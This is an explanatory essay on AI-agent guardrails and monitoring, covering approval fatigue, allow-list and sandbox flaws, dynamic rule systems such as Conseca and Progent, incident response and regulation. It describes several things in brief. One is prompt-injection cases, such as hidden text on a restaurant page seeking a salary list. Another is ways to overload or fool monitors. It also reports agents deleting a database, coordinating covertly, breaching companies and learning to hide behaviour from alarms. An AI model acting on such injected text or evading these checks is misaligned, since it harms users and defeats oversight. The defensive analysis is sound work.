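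A monitor's computation can grow faster than the length of the task. Suppose a monitor rereads the whole record before each action, and each step adds 1,000 tokens. Over *n* steps it reads 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. That is 55,000 tokens for a 10-step task and 1,275,000 for a 50-step task, about 23 times as many for a task five times as long. A monitor can reduce this computation by storing its earlier work or by reading only the latest steps, but the second method may miss a theft spread over a long run.

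Some defences require extra runs of the protected model. MELON runs the agent a second time, without the user's request, to see whether it still makes the same tool calls. One safeguard in the seven-part stack sends the model four altered copies of each request and compares the answers. It reduced successful attacks from 74% to 65%, a small gain for so many extra calls. The strong safeguard in that stack was a model with 8 billion parameters, slightly larger than the 7-billion-parameter model it protected.

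### People who approve without reading

Developers often make a person the last guardrail by having them approve the system's actions. After approving many harmless requests, people tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic suspected that this had happened to many Claude Code users.

Tired reviewers also tend to miss the same things as the software. In Anthropic's study of planted dangerous commands, the testers rejected about one in seven. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. A person who reviews only what a monitor has passed may therefore add less protection than their overall record suggests.

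A monitor that sends difficult cases to people can also look better than it is if the developer counts every referral as a success, which assumes that somebody competent reads it. One of the judges in Yang's test referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if the reviewer stopped all 47, and 9.8% if the reviewer stopped none. A reviewer as alert as Anthropic's testers would stop about six, for a miss rate of around 8.7%. Real reviewers might do much better with a few well-explained referrals than with a stream of routine prompts.

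### A list of safe commands that helped an attacker

Reading approval prompts carefully doesn't help either when a command can run without one, as a flaw in the programming tool Cursor allowed. Cursor's agent can run commands on a developer's computer, and users can avoid constant prompts by listing commands it may run without asking. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, explains that some commands built into the computer's command line could run even if they weren't on the list and the user hadn't approved them.

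An attacker could therefore plant instructions in something the agent read and have the agent quietly change settings that other programs rely on. The next routine command would run under those settings and could execute the attacker's code. If the command was on the user's approved list, it ran automatically, because the list checked the command's name and not the settings it ran under. Otherwise, the user was asked to approve a familiar command and had no visible reason to refuse.

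The underlying fault was the unchecked commands, but the list also removed one of the obstacles to attacks that relied on a routine command. Help Net Security, reporting on OWASP's review, concludes that the list made the attack easier because it approved the commands the attacker needed. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report from the security company that found the flaw, describes other versions of the attack that worked even when the list was empty.

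The company reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor released a fix in January 2026. The flaw's entry in MITRE's public register, *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed no exploitation at the time. Cursor now asks for approval whenever it can't classify a command. This fixes the flaw but gives users more prompts to read, so they may review each one less carefully.

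Lisichkin recommends abandoning approved lists and running the agent's commands in an isolated environment. Isolation deals better with hidden settings because it limits the damage whatever the command does. But it needs to be tamper-proof. A flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI (CVE-2025-59532) let the agent's own output change the boundary of its sandbox. Both cases fit Perrow's warning that safety devices add complexity and can create new kinds of accident.

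### Monitors that read hostile text

An attacker's text can fool a monitor that reads it, and the attacks on detectors in *The Attacker Moves Second* fooled the detector and the agent together. This is worse if the monitor can approve actions on the user's behalf, because the attacker can then get actions approved without the user's consent.

Developers can withhold the most dangerous material from the model that judges an agent's actions, as Anthropic does when it hides tool results from Claude Code's classifier. This leaves attackers fewer ways to influence the judge, but Yang points out that an attacker who controls the text of a proposed action can still use that text to target it. An attachment's name or the body of an outgoing email might be enough.

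A monitor's own access creates another risk. Suppose the developer lets Dana's monitor open attachments to tell the budget from the salary list, and has it email a summary of anything suspicious. The monitor now has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. A monitor that can only answer "allow" or "block" is much less useful to someone trying to steal data.

An attacker who wants to disrupt Dana's work can exploit even that monitor. An email written to look like an attack could make the monitor block every reply to Tom. The salary list would stay private, but the assistant could no longer do its job. A strict monitor can therefore protect confidentiality while letting an attacker reduce availability.

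### When a monitor stops working

The harness must also handle a monitor that doesn't respond. It can "fail open", carrying out calls without the check, or "fail closed", carrying out no calls until the monitor returns. Failing open lets Dana keep working but gives an attacker a reason to overload the monitor. An overload can also happen without an attacker. In July 2026, traffic from OpenAI's agents brought down a shared package service, unintentionally as far as anyone has reported.

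If guardrails fail closed, the agent can act only when every guardrail in its path is working. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year. With three such monitors whose outages are independent, the agent would be unable to act for about 26 hours a year.

The model behind a monitor can also change while the monitor keeps running. Yang requested the same Claude model for 112 batches of judgements and found that a different version had answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field in the response recording which model had replied. A harness that checks only whether its monitor has answered would not detect the change. Such a change could greatly affect how many dangerous actions the monitor misses. Across three sets of runs involving two versions of Claude Sonnet, the share missed ranged from 3.8% to 17%, though the instructions also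 differed between some of the runs.

A harness can fail open for some tools and fail closed for others. While the monitor is down, Dana's harness could still let the assistant look up her calendar but hold outgoing email until the monitor returns, so Tom would get his budget late.

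## Why change guardrails while a system is running?

Suppose the developer of Dana's assistant has to decide before release which addresses it may write to. A short list would stop the assistant from answering a new client, and a long one would let it send the salary list to almost anybody. A dynamic guardrail sets or changes some of its limits during the run, so the developer doesn't have to choose one set of limits for all tasks. But limits set during the run can be wrong in ways that nobody had a chance to catch in testing.

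### The argument for dynamic guardrails

The argument is that some limits have to be set or changed while a system is running, because developers can't try every interaction before release and because systems and their attackers change afterwards. The third reason given is that some of the facts that decide whether an action is safe, such as who asked for it, what the agent has read and which task it is doing, exist only during the run.

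The claim about interactions is well supported, since even a small harness can have more than a thousand combinations of parts. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that an AI system may respond differently to the same input, so even a tested interaction can turn out differently later. Both points are reasons to check actions during the run, but not to change the rules, because a fixed rule, such as one against emailing addresses outside the company, also covers combinations that nobody has tested.

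Changes in tools and attacks after release are also well documented, such as the poisoned version of postmark-mcp and the adaptive attacks that defeated 12 defences. Most of these changes take days or months, so a developer can respond with a software update between runs. A guardrail needs to change during a run only if the tool or attack changes and causes damage within that run.

The claim about facts that exist only during the run is the most important, but fixed rules can use many of these facts. For example, the two-state machine that blocks outside messages after a private read keeps the same rule throughout and only tracks what the assistant has read. Facts expressed in ordinary language are harder to use. Code can't easily work out from "send Tom the latest budget" that the assistant should write only to Tom. Something has to turn Dana's sentence into limits after she types it.

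The argument supports changing only some guardrails while a system is running. Many limits can stay fixed if the code that applies them keeps a record of the run, but limits that depend on the task can't be set until the task is known.

### Rules written for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes rules for each task and ordinary code enforces them. The model receives the user's request, documentation for the tools, some sample rules and any other information the developer has marked as trusted, such as a list of known email addresses. It doesn't see the bodies of emails, where an attacker could leave instructions. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may use it and what arguments a call may contain, and gives a reason that a person can read.

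In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. The model's rules let the agent send mail only from Alice, only to company addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They don't let it delete anything. Such rules can also block replies the user wants sent. A reply to an urgent email headed "Server down" would fail the check because its subject line doesn't contain the word "urgent".

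Tsai and Bagdasarian, who work at Google, tried Conseca on 20 office tasks, five times each. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security flaws to an employee.

| Rules | Tasks completed (of 20) | Stopped inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed: nothing that changes data | 0.0 | yes |
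| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to follow any instructions in urgent emails. But both sets of fixed rules were extreme, and a developer could have written a set between them. The test shows that a model can write usable rules for a task, but it doesn't show that a careful set of fixed rules would do worse. The researchers wrote the tasks and call the results preliminary.

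Conseca also judges each action separately, so it could approve every one of a thousand emails that together flood somebody's inbox.

### Permissions that change as the task proceeds

Open-ended requests such as "do whatever Tom asks in his email" are as hard for Conseca as for CaMeL. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by letting the rules change as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. It then finds that the list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's own Slack account, so a model proposes letting the agent read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model proposes restricting the posts to that account.

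But an attacker's instructions arrive in the same emails, so they could lead to similar proposals. Progent therefore compares the proposed rules with the current ones before applying them. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that the current rules *P* allow, and let *P*′ be the proposed rules. If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the agent could already make every call that the new rules allow. Progent classifies this as a narrowing and applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion, which needs approval.

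An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the old and new rules. It checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones would block. Exchanging one permission for another therefore counts as an expansion. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same, whatever the model has read. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

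When GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote the rules, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.0% of the time with Progent, compared with 39.9% without it. On Agent Security Bench, the success rate was 3.9% with Progent and 70.3% without it. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

Nearly all of the improvement on AgentDojo came from rules that the model wrote before the agent took its first step. These rules alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, so changing them during the run accounted for only 1.5 points of the 38.9-point reduction. The benchmark may understate the value of later changes, because the user's goal is clear in many of its requests.

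The headline figures also don't measure how much protection monotonic confinement adds when GPT-4o writes bad rules. To represent a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, so the solver's comparison never prevented one. The figures therefore measure only how well GPT-4o wrote the rules.

### A run in which the assistant loses the right to send mail

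Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send Tom the budget, then look at a restaurant's website and put Thursday's lunch in her calendar. The assistant is allowed to read the shared folder, open websites, edit the calendar and email anyone in Dana's contacts. But as soon as the assistant opens a page from outside the company, the harness removes its permission to send email.

The restaurant's page contains hidden text asking for the salary list to be sent to a salesman Dana once met.

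| Call | Right to send mail before | Decision | Right to send mail after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the newest budget | contacts only | allow | contacts only |
| 2. Email it to Tom | contacts only | allow | contacts only |
| 3. Open the restaurant's page | contacts only | allow | none |
| 4. Email the salary list to the salesman | none | block | none |
| 5. Add lunch to the calendar | none | allow | none |

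The salesman's address is in Dana's contacts, so the original permission would have allowed the theft. The harness stops it without detecting the hidden text, and the assistant can still finish Dana's task.

The calls allowed after step 3 are a subset of those allowed before it, so Progent wouldn't require approval for the change. If the hidden text then led the model to propose restoring permission to send mail, the solver would classify the proposal as an expansion, and Dana would have to approve it.

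The order of the steps matters, because if the assistant had opened the page first, the harness would have held back Tom's budget too. Dana could then approve that one email, or the harness could clear the prompt and start again with the original permissions. A reset would also have to remove anything the assistant had copied from the page into its memory. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a similar reset for an agent that receives a new request after reading untrusted text. It is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned, which here would include the restaurant's opening hours. In their view, it is an open problem how to change permissions safely while the untrusted text is still in the prompt.

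### Updates after an incident

An incident in one run may show that a rule or detector should change for every later run. Some changes are narrow and easy to predict. For example, once someone had discovered that postmark-mcp was copying emails, a developer could block the affected version. Retraining a detector is much less predictable. After researchers at the University of Utah retrained a detector on fake pop-ups, it began to flag many harmless pop-ups.

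In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. National Law Review reports that one suggested method is to replay the agent's recorded actions. A replay can show whether a new monitor would have raised an alarm, but not what the agent would have tried next if the monitor had blocked it. Running the agent again may not show that either, because AI incidents can be hard to reproduce, as participants at NIST's May workshop noted, according to ExecutiveGov.

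An update can also fix the wrong problem. OpenAI's repairs after the July outage didn't stop agents from using the package service as a message board, and the agents were posting to each other again the day after testing resumed. Replaying the outage might have shown that the repair worked without revealing the cooperation between agents that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Under the practices, recovery from an incident during a model's training should also avoid reinforcing the behaviour that caused it or making later misbehaviour harder to detect. If developers train a model to avoid setting off an alarm, for instance, it may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

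### Emergency action

Sometimes the operator has no time to write a better rule and has to pause the agent, revoke its credentials or undo what it has done. Workshop participants warned that agent failures and automated attacks may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. The October practices therefore call for automatic shutdown of affected runs and a pause for similar agents. They also call for operators to have shutdown policies for cases where a monitor fails or is tampered with, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports.

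Pausing an agent doesn't cancel its access. If an attacker had copied the assistant's mail credential before the harness stopped the run, the attacker could keep using it. Workshop participants warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach many services, and they wanted more attention to containment based on what the agent is authorised to do. For Dana, this would mean cancelling the assistant's credentials for mail, files and the calendar. If the assistant had been using her own login, cancelling it would lock her out too.

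An agent may also leave behind other ways to get in. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends looking for new app permissions, published packages and notes to other agents. It points out that the October practices call for an AI company to revoke only the credentials it controls. If an outside agent has entered another company's systems, that company has to revoke its own credentials.

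A rollback returns files or settings to an earlier state. Qi and colleagues include rollback and human takeover among the basic safeguards of an agent system. Rollback restored the database that Replit's agent deleted, but it can't undo an email that Tom has read.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. If the assistant has cancelled Thursday's meeting but not yet told anyone the new time, a pause leaves everyone with the wrong information. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises teams to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking a live service and how much damage doing nothing would cause.

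### Objections and replies

Every update is an untested change to a system that had already passed its tests. A new rule against sending files with "salary" in their names might stop the theft of the salary list but also block a job offer. Operators can find such mistakes by first running the rule in observation mode, which records what the rule would have blocked but lets everything through. In a system that takes 100,000 actions a day, a rule that wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms on the first day.

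Observation mode reveals less about how well the rule protects the system, because there may be no attack during the trial. It also provides no protection in the meantime, which makes it unsuitable for an emergency. A rule written for a single task has no earlier traffic to observe. Neither the Conseca nor the Progent experiments tested this approach. The October practices recommend that operators test and red-team controls before deploying them, but report no results from doing so.

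The model that writes the rules can also be misled. Conseca withholds email bodies from that model, but its prototype treats file names and email addresses as trusted. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that even an address could contain instructions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca's design assumes the rule-writing model is safe, and adds that a compromised planner could look for ways around the rules.

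Fixed prohibitions can limit the damage. Progent checks its fixed rules first, so if Dana's company forbids payments to new accounts, no rule that the model writes can permit one. But fixed permissions are also final, so if a fixed rule always allows the assistant to read the shared folder, a later update can't stop it. A developer who wants updates only to tighten a fixed minimum of restrictions should therefore use the fixed rules to forbid things, not to allow them.

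That protection follows from the order in which Progent applies the rules, but the AgentDojo experiment didn't test it. Shi and colleagues deliberately left out fixed prohibitions and used fixed rules only to allow some read-only tools. They report that handwritten rules could reduce successful attacks on Agent Security Bench to zero, but those rules drew on human knowledge that the model didn't have.

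Even tightening the rules can do harm. Shi and colleagues treat it as safe because it only removes permissions. That argument is good when the concern is confidentiality but weaker when it is availability, because a hostile web page might cause the model to remove the assistant's permission to answer Tom. The solver would apply that change automatically, but restoring the permission would require approval.

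The usual safeguard against the danger of wider permissions is to require a person's approval. Progent rarely needed this approval in the AgentDojo experiment, where only 6% of updates expanded permissions. No attacks succeeded with manual approval, but this result assumes a user who would never allow unrestricted payments or add a malicious address to the permitted recipients. It doesn't show what would happen if the user had approval fatigue.

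The automatic approvals give a better idea of what happens with a careless user. Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks in that setting, including one that told the model to update the rules to allow the attacker's action. These increased the success rate only slightly. The result is encouraging, but the test didn't include human attackers, who did better than automated ones against other defences.

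Another objection is that a guardrail may act too late. The TechRadar article reports that, after incidents in 2026, Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police, and Google took about four months to confirm that an agent had breached three companies. An update after such a delay can protect only later runs. Guardrails that act before a call work better, so the harness in the restaurant example removes the right to send mail as soon as the assistant opens the page, instead of waiting for a suspicious email.

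Dynamic guardrails also can't fix a bad design. Progent can't control an agent's built-in tools when it runs as a separate program between the agent and its outside tools. It can't stop an attack that uses only permissions the task needs, such as false information that leads an AI travel agent to book the attacker's hotel. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks of this kind from their results.

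The only good reply to this objection is to fix the design as well. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine rules written by a model with rules written by experts, and to have the system ask the user before high-risk actions such as unlocking a door. Even if the model wrote a bad rule, giving the assistant its own login and no access to the salary list would still protect Dana.

### What official bodies ask for

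Rao and colleagues' report (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It finds wide agreement that organisations need to monitor AI systems after release, but few established methods for doing so. Records may be scattered across many computers, companies share little information about incidents, and gradual changes in behaviour and deliberate deception are hard to detect. The report also leaves open how often to monitor and how much of the work humans should check. These gaps matter for dynamic guardrails because an update based on incomplete records may address the wrong problem.

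The October practices are voluntary and are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies recommend narrow access, single-use computers where possible and a strict list of permitted network addresses. Before agents restart, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. Senior leaders should then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The agencies therefore favour restricting agents quickly and automatically, and lifting restrictions more slowly and deliberately, much as Progent does within a single task.

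The practices use the term "SI agents" instead of "AI agents". ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order directs US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and documents not governed by statute.

The new category of control incidents partly addresses a complaint from industry. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft had told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. But the TechRadar article criticises the practices for leaving prompt injection out of that category and for paying too little attention to the outside companies that agents harm. It also argues that monitoring should cover the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. Records from this monitoring would be useful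 to Dana's employer, since it can't inspect everything that happens inside another company's model.

In its November 2026 report on its May workshop, NIST plans further guidance rather than new requirements. It intends to update its main incident-response guide and examine how organisations should log the behaviour of AI systems. Participants also asked for contracts that require vendors to report incidents and preserve evidence. Without such a contract, Dana's employer might have to investigate a theft using records that only the assistant's vendor holds.

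The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, although its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. These systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Before placing one on the market, its provider will have to manage its risks, test it against measures chosen in advance and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. People must be able to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop. Once it is on the market, the provider must monitor it, correct violations and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

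The Act also requires a new assessment if a provider substantially changes a high-risk system after the first one in a way it hadn't planned. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't need one. It is unclear whether rules written by a model during a run would qualify for this exemption, but a provider could more easily document the possible changes if updates could only tighten a fixed minimum than if the model could rewrite every rule.

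Answering Tom probably wouldn't make Dana's assistant count as high-risk. But if she asked it to rank job applicants, she would be using it for a purpose the Act treats as high-risk, and her employer might take on the provider's duties.
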